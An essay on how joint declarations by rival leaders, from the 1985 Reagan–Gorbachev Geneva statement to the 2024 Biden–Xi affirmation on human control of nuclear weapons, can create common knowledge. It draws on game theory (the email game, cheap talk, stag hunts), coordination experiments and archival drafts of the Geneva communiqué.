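# Joint leader declarations and common knowledge, from Reagan–Gorbachev to Biden–Xi

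## What the declarations say, and what common knowledge is

Leaders of rival states sometimes issue a joint declaration, a text that their governments agree on and publish as their common view. Unlike a treaty, it needs no ratification and usually creates no legal duty. The best-known example dates from 21 November 1985, when Ronald Reagan, the American president, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, ended their first meeting, in Geneva. The two sides agreed in their closing statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the sentence. By then governments were also starting to worry about artificial intelligence. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration on its dangers at Bletchley Park in England, and a year later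 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

By 1985 each superpower had long been able to destroy the other, and both had long known what a nuclear war would do to them. Nobody in either government learned anything about nuclear war from the Geneva sentence, so it is not obvious at first what the sentence added.

In *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, a comment on the 2022 text, the journalist John Gittings (2022) quotes an analysis from the European Leadership Network, a think tank, on why Britain and France had been reluctant to repeat the 1985 sentence. According to the analysis, one private argument was that the sentence was already implicit in policy and so did not need saying. Another was that saying it would bring pressure for changes in nuclear policy that London and Paris did not want.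 These arguments could both be right, because a sentence that tells its audience nothing new can still give people something to hold a government to once the government has said it publicly.

The Lima affirmation raises the same question, because the two presidents affirmed a limit that neither seemed about to cross. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, American Presidency Project, 2024).

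### The four texts

| Date | Issuers | Operative words | Form | Legal status | Fact, intention or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 1985, Geneva | Reagan and Gorbachev, for the United States and the Soviet Union | "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | Joint text | Political statement, not a treaty | Fact and rule, with an intention two sentences later |
| 3 January 2022 | Leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States | The same words | Five-leader text | Political statement, not a treaty | Fact and rule, with intentions further on |
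| 16 November 2024, Lima | The American and Chinese governments, separately | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Parallel readouts | Each government's own account of a meeting | Rule |
| 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the European Union | "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | Declaration of attending countries | Political declaration, not a treaty | Fact, with intentions and a few rules around it |

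The last column matters because the three kinds of sentence need to be read differently. "Cannot be won" is a claim about the world, true or false whatever the two governments decide, while "must never be fought" is a rule. The Geneva text also states an intention, that the sides "will not seek to achieve military superiority". All three appear in one short paragraph on security, in a long document that also covers consulates in New York and Kiev, cancer research and nuclear fusion. Near the top, the two sides noted that serious differences remained.

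In the 2022 text the five leaders "affirm" the Geneva wording verbatim. Former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn pointed out in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022) that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never before affirmed it together. In the next sentence the leaders added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. Each state also said it intended to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use. All five governments endorsed the same text. Britain published it as a policy paper on 3 January, and Xinhua's *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022) gave Chinese readers of English the full text a day later.

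The Lima meeting produced no such document. Each government published its own account, although people often speak of a Biden–Xi statement and Sullivan himself said that the two countries had made "this statement" for the first time. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) sets the two accounts side by side. In the White House version, the leaders "affirmed" the need for human control; in the Chinese foreign ministry's English version, they "stressed" it. Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua uses neither verb for this point. It ends a longer sentence on AI by saying that the two sides "should" keep the decision under human control. These differences are small and the substance matches, but neither government published an agreed sentence that others can quote.

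Unlike the other declarations, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was issued by countries and carries no leaders' names. It ends with a list of those "represented" at the summit. Reports at the time described countries as signing it, but the published version has no signatures, and New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. The sentence in the table is the countries' assessment of the dangers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their intentions are mostly about working together, and they "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". The declaration's firmest rule applies to others, since the countries affirmed that those who develop frontier AI, in practice mostly companies, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety.

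### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Philosophers and game theorists generally hold that when people say together what each already knows, they make it common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says openly, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, that the others know she knows, and so on without end.

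Before the remark, the students had *mutual knowledge*: everyone knew the thing, and nothing followed about what anyone thought the others knew. After it they had *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and the chain never stops. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in his 1969 book *Convention*. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave the version for two people that economists still use. Written out for two governments and some proposition A, it looks like this:

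- M₁(A): each government knows A.
- M₂(A): each government knows M₁(A).
- Mₙ(A): each government knows Mₙ₋₁(A).
- C(A), common knowledge of A: M₁(A), M₂(A), M₃(A) and all the rest hold.

Mutual knowledge requires only the first line. Because a government can only know what is true, each line implies the ones before it but not the one after it.

Let A be the proposition that nobody can win a nuclear war. In 1985, M₁(A) probably held, at least among the top leaders, but M₂(A) might still have failed. An American planner could be sure that a nuclear war would ruin both countries but unsure whether the Soviet general staff saw it that way, and a Soviet planner could have the same doubt about the Americans. Each would then have a reason to prepare for an opponent who thought he could win, and each would mistake the other's preparations for a sign that he did. If so, the 1985 declaration could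 have taught each side something about the other even if it taught neither anything about nuclear war.

An endless chain of knowledge looks like too much for any human mind, let alone a government, and Lewis saw the difficulty. His way out was to ask for a *basis*, some state of affairs from which the whole chain follows. In the encyclopedia's reconstruction, the basis has to meet these conditions:

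- Everyone knows that it obtains.
- Anyone who knows that it obtains can tell that everyone else knows it too.
- Anyone who knows that it obtains can infer the thing in question from it.

The parties must also know that they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Then nobody has to work through the levels one by one, because each party has reason to believe any level that comes into question.

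The publication of a joint statement is a natural candidate for the basis of common knowledge, since both governments know of it and neither can suppose that the other missed it. The condition that both draw the same conclusions from it is harder for rival states to meet, because they work in different languages and have different military doctrines. If the American and Soviet staffs took "cannot be won" to mean different things, they would have had common knowledge of the publication but not of its meaning. This is one reason why agreeing on the words in advance could matter.

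Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because his analysis was about belief, and shared beliefs can be false. Game theorists often work with a weaker standard, *common p-belief*, in which each party believes something with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that the others do, and so on. Governments could at best hope for something like this, since they cannot read each other's minds.

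### Cheap talk

The obvious worry about declarations is that anyone can issue one. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) counts a message as cheap talk if it has no direct effect on the players' payoffs. Such a message can achieve something only through what the listener does after hearing it.

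Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, his notes for a graduate course at MIT, that every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the words carry no information. The listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to choose words with care, and the listener is therefore right to ignore them. Words can carry information only where the interests of the two sides overlap to some degree. If one side gains exactly what the other loses, only babbling is possible.

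Talk can still help. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that communication generally leads to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible because talking is easy. In his earlier paper, Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each firm would rather be the one that enters, but none gains if they all do. Talking beforehand helped the firms coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflicted even a little.

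The superpowers were in a roughly similar position. Both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but each could gain in a crisis by seeming more willing than the other to risk one. The analogy with market entry is loose, since Farrell's result depends on a particular pattern of payoffs. But it suggests that a joint sentence about nuclear war could convey some information, though perhaps less than its wording implies.

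It is partly an open question whether the four declarations are cheap talk. None is legally binding, and a foreign government cannot easily check another's beliefs about nuclear war or its launch procedures. But it is doubtful that the declarations are costless, because a leader who breaks a public promise may lose support among voters or allies, and a private assurance carries less of that risk.

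### Words, belief and intention

The claim that a declaration "creates common knowledge" could refer to knowledge of at least three things: that the parties said the words, that they believe them, or that they will act on them.

The wording of a declaration is the easiest part to make common knowledge. Once both governments have published a joint text, neither can deny having agreed to it, and both know this. In the Lima case, it instead became common knowledge that each government had published an account in which both presidents supported human control. But common knowledge that someone said something is not common knowledge that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* illustrates this with a cook who tells a table of diners that at least one of them has sauce on her face. His announcement gives them common knowledge of this only if he is telling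 the truth. Otherwise, they have at most a common belief.

The planners in the example above were unsure what the other side believed. The encyclopedia's story of a clumsy waiter fits their situation better than the classroom example does. He spills gravy on a guest's silk gown and says, "It was my fault." She already knew that, and he could tell from her glare that she knew. He wanted her to know that *he* knew. The factual half of the Geneva sentence could have worked the same way, with each side telling the other that it, too, knew that nobody could win a nuclear war. Unlike the waiter, though, a government might gain by pretending. One that privately thought it could win would have good reason to say that nobody could. The sentence alone could not show what either side believed, so each had to judge it against what it knew of the other's forces and doctrine.

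The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* discusses the difference between an assertion and a promise. When someone asserts that it is too cold to swim and the others accept it, they all stop treating a warm day as a possibility. A promise to mow the lawn is harder to describe this way, because the speaker also takes on a job. "A nuclear war cannot be won" is an assertion, while "They will not seek to achieve military superiority" is much closer to a promise. "Must never be fought" falls somewhere between the two. It is in the passive voice and names nobody, so a government can sincerely accept the rule while expecting the other side to hold back.

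Gittings makes this point against the 2022 text. If a nuclear war must never be fought, he argues, then the threat behind deterrence is either a bluff or a genuine threat to do what must never be done. A defender of deterrence could reply that making the threat follows the rule, because the threat is meant to prevent the war. Either way, all five leaders could believe the sentence and still intend to launch if attacked, so readers can't infer their intentions from it.

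Leaders also leave office, and their successors may not share their intentions. In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, due to take over in two months, would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said.

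## How a public statement creates common knowledge and a private message does not

Intentions are a problem even when leaders stay in office, because what a government is willing to do often depends on what it expects its rival to do. A small game models this dependence exactly and shows why a government might announce something publicly instead of sending a private note.

### Two governments and one danger

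Two hypothetical governments, North and South, must each choose between restraint and pushing ahead with something dangerous, such as a new class of weapon. The table gives North's payoff first and South's second.

| | South restrains | South pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **North restrains** | 4, 4 | −6, 2 |
| **North pushes ahead** | 2, −6 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are invented. Joint restraint is the best outcome for both governments, and neither does better by pushing ahead when the other restrains. If South restrains, North gets 4 by restraining and only 2 by pushing ahead. But if South pushes ahead, North gets 0 by pushing ahead too and −6 by restraining. So there are two stable outcomes, or equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both push ahead. Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down large game only if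 they work together.

How sure must North be of South before it restrains? Let q be the probability that South restrains. North can then expect:

- from restraint, 4q − 6(1 − q), which comes to 10q − 6;
- from pushing ahead, 2q + 0(1 − q), which comes to 2q.

Restraint is a best choice for North only if 10q − 6 is at least 2q, which means that q, the probability North assigns to South's restraint, must be at least 0.75. If North thinks South is twice as likely to show restraint as not, q is only about 0.67, so North should still push ahead.

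South makes the same calculation about North, so North's decision about weapons depends on its beliefs about South's beliefs. To predict what South will do, North has to estimate how sure South is of North, which depends partly on how sure South thinks North is of South.

### The email game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) describes two players who learn a great deal about each other's knowledge and still cannot act on it. His game fits North and South with small changes.

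Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the table above applies. If it is not, joint restraint achieves nothing, so its payoff is 0 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay the same, and each side does best by pushing ahead whatever the other does. Only North's scientists learn whether the danger is real.

If the danger is real, a machine in North's capital automatically sends South a private message saying so. South's machine automatically confirms, North's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each government then sees how many messages its own machine has sent, and makes its choice.

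On average about a hundred messages go out before one disappears. Each one that arrives adds to what the governments know about each other. After the first, both know that the danger is real. After the confirmation, North knows that South knows, and after the next message South knows that North knows that. One might expect them to restrain after five messages, or at any rate after fifty. They never do if they reason carefully, and the argument goes one case at a time:

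1. North learns that the danger is not real. It pushes ahead, because that is best whatever South does.
2. South receives nothing. Either the danger is not real, which has probability 0.5, or it is real and the message went missing, which has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. South therefore puts 0.5/0.505, about 0.99, on there being no danger, in which case North is pushing ahead. Restraint would very probably cost South 6 and could gain it at most 2, so South pushes ahead.
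3. North knows that the danger is real and has sent its message, but no confirmation comes. Either its own message went missing (probability 0.01), or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). North puts 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), which is 1/(2 − 0.01) or about 0.503, on its own message having gone missing. In that case South received nothing and is pushing ahead, as in case 2. So South restrains with probability 0.497 at most. North needs 0.75, and it pushes ahead.
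4. South has received the message and confirmed it, and then hears nothing more. It puts 0.503 on its confirmation having gone missing. In that case North is in the position of case 3 and is pushing ahead, so South does too.

The same calculation applies to North after its second message, to South after its second, and so on without end. Whoever sent the last message always has the same two explanations for the silence, and the worse one is always slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.503. After a hundred messages, both governments know that the danger is real, and each knows that the other knows, through many layers. Yet both push ahead and get 0 when they could have had 4.

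The result depends on the payoffs. If a side that restrained alone lost only 1 instead of 6, restraint would be the better choice whenever the other side restrained with a probability of at least one third. A probability of 0.497 would then be high enough for North to restrain without hearing a reply, and a single message could be enough. Private messages fail when a side would lose heavily by being the only one to hold back, which is how rivals in an arms race usually see their position.

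The argument also works only if both governments follow it to the end and each expects the other to do so. Rubinstein called his example paradoxical, and he did not test it on people.

### What a public announcement changes

Now suppose that an independent panel of scientists announces the danger at a press conference. Each government has a 1% chance of missing the broadcast, whether or not the other sees it, and the panel would make no announcement if there were no danger.

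A government that hears the broadcast is certain of the danger and 99% sure that the other side heard it too. If South restrains on hearing it, North's expected payoff is 3.90 from restraint (4 × 0.99 − 6 × 0.01) and 1.98 from pushing ahead (2 × 0.99). So North restrains, and by the same calculation so does South. Neither is waiting for a reply, so neither has to interpret the lack of one.

The failure rate is 1% in both cases, so the important difference is in who learns what from whom. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's model in much this way, by adding a mediator who informs both players alike. Coordination survives there if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs. With the payoffs above, it survives even if each government misses the broadcast up to a quarter of the time.

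Strict common knowledge is more than the two governments need. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker standard, common p-belief. The definition starts with an event that each party believes has happened, with probability at least p, whenever it happens. If each party also believes some further claim with probability at least p whenever the event happens, that claim is then common p-belief. This is Lewis's idea of a basis, with probabilities in place of knowledge.

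Whenever both governments hear the broadcast, each assigns probability 0.99 to both having heard it, so the danger is common 0.99-belief. Common 0.75-belief would have been enough for both to restrain. If each government restrains whenever it hears the broadcast, North needs only a 0.75 chance that South heard it to choose restraint, and the same is true for South.

No number of private messages passes this test. If exactly ten messages were sent and the tenth was lost, the event "at least ten messages were sent" is true, but the government that sent the ninth has received no reply. It assigns a probability of only 0.497 to a tenth having been sent, below the required 0.75. The same is true for a hundred messages or a thousand. The danger is therefore never common 0.75-belief, even when both governments know of it, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels.

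Morris (1996) proved in *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* that strong belief at each separate layer does not guarantee common p-belief. Two governments can almost always believe a statement with probability close to 1, believe with probability close to 1 that the other believes it, and so on through every layer, yet the statement may never be common p-belief for any p above one half. A government therefore can't assume that a series of separate reassurances, however strong each one is, has the same effect as a public event.

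Information can reach many people without becoming common knowledge. If the intelligence services of two countries steal the same report, each government can read it without knowing that the other has. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism in their courtyard through a crack in the curtains, without seeing that the others are watching.

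The broadcast makes joint restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. If each government expects the other to ignore the press conference and push ahead, both will push ahead, and neither will regret its choice given what the other did. With private messages, pushing ahead was the only outcome that careful players could reach. The broadcast adds joint restraint as a second possible outcome, but something else has to determine which one they reach.

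The other limit is that a private conversation can also create common knowledge. Two leaders alone in a room do not have Rubinstein's problem, because when one speaks, both can see that the other has heard. A private talk would work as well as a declaration if governments consisted only of their leaders.

The people who draw up war plans, build weapons and advise the next leader are not in the room when two leaders talk privately. Each leader can brief his own staff, but an American planner still won't know whether his Soviet counterpart was briefed, what he was told, or whether he has the same doubts about the American. According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the email game, coordination can still fail when more than two players meet openly but never all together. A published text reaches the planners of both countries at once, and each can be fairly sure that the others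 have read it.

### Chwe on ceremonies and advertisements

Michael Chwe applied the same reasoning to social life in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that much of the effect of a coronation or a festival comes from its publicity, whereas scholars often explain it by its content, such as the story it tells or the feelings it stirs. Many people will obey a ruler only if they expect others to obey, so it matters to each spectator that all the others are watching too. Chwe emphasized gatherings in which people sit in a circle facing inwards, because everyone there can see everyone else paying attention.

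Chwe's modern example was advertising. Some goods, such as a new kind of computer, are worth having mainly if other people have them. A buyer wants to know that others have seen the advertisement and that they also know it has a large audience. Chwe found that sellers of these goods tended to advertise on the most popular television programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. If advertising only informed individuals, a million viewers of one famous programme should be worth about as much as a million spread over twenty obscure ones. The premium could have other causes, including the prestige of a famous programme, but it fits his account well.

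A joint press conference resembles Chwe's inward-facing circle, in that each delegation watches the other hear the words. The comparison is weaker on motives, because people who buy a new computer all want the others to buy it too and gain nothing from misleading them, while rival governments may gain from misleading each other.

### What people do in the laboratory

Rubinstein's result is about players who reason perfectly. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) tested whether ordinary people treat common knowledge differently from other kinds of knowledge. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. The four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

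The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one version, in which participants imagined that they were bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit. He could also make hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only when the price was high. What varied was how the two learned the price:

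- *Private knowledge:* a messenger told the baker, who had no reason to think that the butcher knew.
- *Shared knowledge:* the messenger told both of them, and the baker knew that the butcher knew. In one version the butcher was unaware that the baker knew the price. In another, the butcher knew this too, but was unaware that the baker knew that he himself had heard.
- *Common knowledge:* a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

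About 10% of participants made buns when they had private knowledge, just under half when they had either kind of shared knowledge, and about 90% when a loudspeaker announced the price. The loudspeaker had this effect even though bakers with shared knowledge already knew the price and knew that the butcher knew it.

The middle figure does not fit the email game well. Careful players should not take the risk on a few layers of shared knowledge, but about half of these people did. The two shared conditions also produced similar results, although one was a layer deeper. People seem to distinguish "we both know" from "it's out in the open", but not much in between.

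Later work has mostly extended the finding to new settings. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reviews a series of such studies and concludes that people are highly sensitive to the distinction. In one, participants had to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" over a video link to a panel of judges, who were actually a recording. Some participants believed the judges did not know the singer could see them, and others believed the link was openly two-way. Singers were embarrassed in both cases, but much more so when they believed the link was openly two-way.

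James Lee and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who was also on the 2014 team, studied blunt and indirect speech. Their participants read stories about a bribe, a threat or a sexual overture, worded with varying directness, and then judged what each character thought the other was thinking. After a hint, participants grew less certain with each added layer of belief, while after a blunt proposition they stayed certain at every layer. Diplomats know that a hint lets both sides go on as if nobody had said anything. However, the two sides can't build much on a hint.

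Pinker took part in most of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from unconnected laboratories. His 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, extends the idea much further. His summary for the Next Big Idea Club, *From Game Theory to Gossip*, uses the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which a boy says aloud what every onlooker can already see and deference turns into ridicule. Maier's review of the book, *Steven Pinker — the problem with 'common knowledge'* (2025), lists nuclear deterrents, bank runs and show trials among its cases. The experiments give little support for the nuclear case, since none of the players described here had an enemy.

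#### Do people reason from a public event?

An announcement could get people to act together without any reasoning about what others think. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker mention corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon, presumably without thinking about one another. The researchers wanted to know whether a public event leads people to draw the long chain of conclusions that Lewis described.

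In one study, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one version, a car crashes in front of both of them while they are talking in their garden. In others, only Edward sees it and Sally hears about it later from her roommate. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward held beliefs of up to six layers, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". When the event was public, the average rating fell only from 76% at two layers to about 73% at six.

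The researchers then showed them a sentence with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. In the public version, 63% said yes, compared with 23% when Sally had heard about the crash without Edward's knowledge. In a second study, which used cartoon videos with 57 people, the figures were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for a private one.

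The samples were small, and the participants were judging characters in a story and had nothing at stake. Still, the results roughly fit Lewis's account. People don't work through each level of belief about what others believe, but most accept that those levels exist once an event is plainly public. It also matters that around a fifth of participants wrongly credited the characters with endless knowledge of each other's minds.

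#### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports an experiment on that error, and the results complicate both the case for private messages and the case against them. The experiment uses a game with the same logic as Rubinstein's but no messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, some time between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet for coffee in the canteen. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. If they end up in different places, both receive a heavy penalty.

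Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because their colleague may arrive at 9:00, too late for coffee. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't safely go either, because their colleague may arrive at 8:50 and have that same worry. The reasoning applies to every earlier arrival, back to the first bus. No arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both have time for coffee, so the only strategy that rules out a mismatch is for both to go to their offices every day.

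Across three experiments with 802 people, hardly anyone saw this. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 86% of the time, but when one of them arrived at 8:50, nearly half the pairs chose different places. Two players who always went to their offices, and were confident about it, would each have kept $9.80 of their $10 stake, but the 680 online players kept an average of $2.36. Players also learned little from their losses. In later rounds, about half of those who arrived at 8:50 still chose the canteen.

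Afterwards the researchers asked the players to imagine arriving at 8:10 and say whether it would then be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. 89% wrongly said that it would. When asked what arrival time would make the canteen safe, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time.

The players may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, or they may have understood the game and doubted their partners. Bolander and colleagues accept that they have not settled the matter. In interviews with a separate class of twelve students, who played a version with numbered cards, most believed in a safe cut-off that does not exist, which suggests real misunderstanding.

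The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because Thomas and his colleagues told their participants exactly who knew what, while Bolander's team left the players to work it out. Governments usually have to work it out too. The canteen game therefore suggests that private messages may work better than Rubinstein's argument allows, because people who have exchanged a few assurances will often trust them. But their confidence may be unjustified, and they may find this out only in a borderline case. A public statement would help partly by giving them good grounds for that confidence.

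### Aumann's objection

So far the announcement has been about a fact, such as the price of hot dogs or the danger. Declarations also contain promises, which face an objection that making them public doesn't answer. Robert Aumann, who had given economists their definition of common knowledge in 1976, raised it in his 1990 paper *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*.

Suppose North promises to restrain but has secretly decided to push ahead. It gets 2 if South restrains and 0 if South pushes ahead, so it wants South to restrain and has every reason to make the promise. A North that does intend to restrain has an even stronger reason to make it, because it gets 4 if South restrains and −6 if South pushes ahead. Since North would make the same promise either way, South learns nothing about North's intentions from hearing it. Televising the promise only makes it common knowledge that North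 made it.

In their 1996 article on cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin responded to this objection by distinguishing two properties of promises. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. North's promise is self-committing because, if North expects South to restrain, it gets 4 by keeping its word and 2 by breaking it. A promise is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. North's promise is not self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of his argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag.

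There is good reason to side with them, at least in this game. North would push ahead only if it feared that South would. If North expects South to believe its promise, it also expects South to show restraint, and then North does better by showing restraint too. If North lied and South believed it, North would get 2 instead of the 4 it could have had by keeping its promise. Aumann's liar makes sense if he decided before he spoke and can't change his mind, or if he expects nobody to believe him, in which case the lie is pointless but does him no harm.

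In experiments, talk mostly helps players coordinate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and three colleagues had players choose between a safe option that earned 800 points whatever the other player did, and a risky one that earned 1,000 if both chose it and nothing if only one did. The risky option was worth taking only if the other player took it with a probability of at least 0.8, slightly higher than North and South need. Players changed partners each round, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

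Without communication, none of the pairs in the later rounds reached the better outcome. When one player could first send a non-binding message about what he or she intended to do, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could send one, 91% did. A player who has sent a message and heard nothing back still has to guess what the other will do. The gap between 53% and 91% is relevant to why two governments would speak together.

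Cooper's game does not quite test Aumann's objection, though, because a player who meant to play safe got 800 whatever the partner did, and so had no motive to mislead. In a 2000 experiment by Gary Charness, such a player did gain from the partner's cooperation. Messages still helped a great deal when players sent them before choosing what to do, but much less when players had to choose first, which is Aumann's case of the speaker whose mind is made up. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared games with and without the motive to mislead in 2001, and found that talk helped less where the motive was present.

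All the players in these experiments could read the payoffs in the instructions, but governments can't see each other's payoffs. If pushing ahead alone were worth 5 to North instead of 2, North would push ahead whatever South did, and would break its promise even if South believed it. South couldn't tell from the declaration, because North would sign it in either case. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how well talk works between rivals, who are often unsure which game the other side is playing. If voters or allies also punished North for breaking a public promise, and this lowered its payoff by more than 1, pushing ahead alone would again be worth less than 4, and North would have reason to keep its word if South showed restraint too.

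## Agreeing on one sentence: Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva, 1985

In Cooper's game, players coordinated best when both sent a message. American and Soviet leaders had done the equivalent well before 1985 by each saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war, but each government still suspected the other of wanting to win one.

### Two governments that already agreed

Reagan used the sentence as early as 17 April 1982, in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982). He was answering critics at home, after talk in his administration about options for fighting a nuclear war had alarmed many people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, he began backtracking in March, when he told a press conference that he did not believe there could be any winners. In the April address he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." But he also argued that the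 United States had to build up its forces, and he rejected a nuclear freeze because he thought it would preserve a Soviet lead.

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner treats the sentence as part of a dramatic change in the administration's rhetoric while officials were worried about the anti-nuclear movement. Planners meanwhile kept preparing for a protracted nuclear war, so a Soviet analyst had some reason to think that Reagan meant the sentence for American voters.

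Reagan repeated the sentence, with a small change, to the Japanese parliament in November 1983. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) wrongly gives this speech as the sentence's first appearance. In his State of the Union address of 25 January 1984, he spoke directly to the Soviet public, saying there was "only one sane policy, for your country and mine", and then repeated the sentence (quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

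Soviet leaders had said much the same. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reported that Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, had several times called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness". In a November 1982 speech, Reagan acknowledged that Soviet leaders had "expressed a sober view of nuclear war" (Reagan Library, 1982). The Time article nevertheless called it a "momentous riddle" whether they believed they could win one.

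Gorbachev had also written privately to Reagan of a common interest in preventing a nuclear war, which he said would be catastrophic for both countries. This was in his first letter to Reagan, dated 24 March 1985, which is included in the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), a collection of declassified documents with summaries.

None of this settled the matter, because each side discounted what the other said. When George Shultz, the American secretary of state, visited the Kremlin in early November 1985, Gorbachev complained that whenever his government signalled a desire for better relations, the Americans called it "propaganda". A few days later Shultz suggested Reagan tell Gorbachev that the United States could not accept "declarations of benign intent". Both remarks come from a memo in *Matlock Chron November 1985 (4)*, a Reagan Library folder of papers from Jack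 Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff.

### The Soviet draft

The same folder contains an early Soviet version of the joint sentence. On 11 November, eight days before the summit, a Soviet diplomat named Sokolov gave Mark Palmer of the State Department a ten-page draft communiqué that included Reagan's sentence almost word for word. In *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Shultz describes the sentence as "right out of an earlier Reagan speech" and does not mention that the Soviet government had proposed it.

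It isn't clear how the sentence got into the draft. The Soviet drafters may have taken it from Reagan's speeches. Officials may also have traded some wording already, since Matlock's covering memo mentions exchanging "further language" as one way to proceed. Reagan could hardly object to a line he had been using for three and a half years. Moscow would gain by having him say it to the Soviet government and not only to his own voters.

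Matlock set out three options for Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. Washington could delay responding to the draft while still discussing the items it cared about, tell the Soviets that an overall document was unlikely, or keep exchanging proposed wording. He recommended the first. The National Security Archive therefore describes Geneva as a summit without a prepared statement, although one side had written most of one.

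Comparing the draft with the text that the two governments issued ten days later shows what happened to the Soviet wording.

| Subject | Soviet draft, 11 November | Published text, 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The sides "will base their relations on the fact that" nobody can win it and nobody must fight it | The sides "have agreed that" nobody can win it and nobody must fight it |
| Other wars | Importance of preventing any war, "conventional or nuclear" | Importance of preventing any war, "whether nuclear or conventional" |
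| Superiority | "Consequently", neither will seek it "or infringe in any other way upon the legitimate security interests" of the other | "They will not seek to achieve military superiority" |
| 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | Both will strictly abide by it | No mention |
| Abolition of nuclear weapons | An ultimate aim | No mention |
| Cuts in nuclear arms | A blank, for language on the arms talks | Early progress, including on the principle of 50% reductions |
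| Cases of individual citizens | Cooperation "without interference in the internal affairs" of either side | Cooperation, with nothing about interference |

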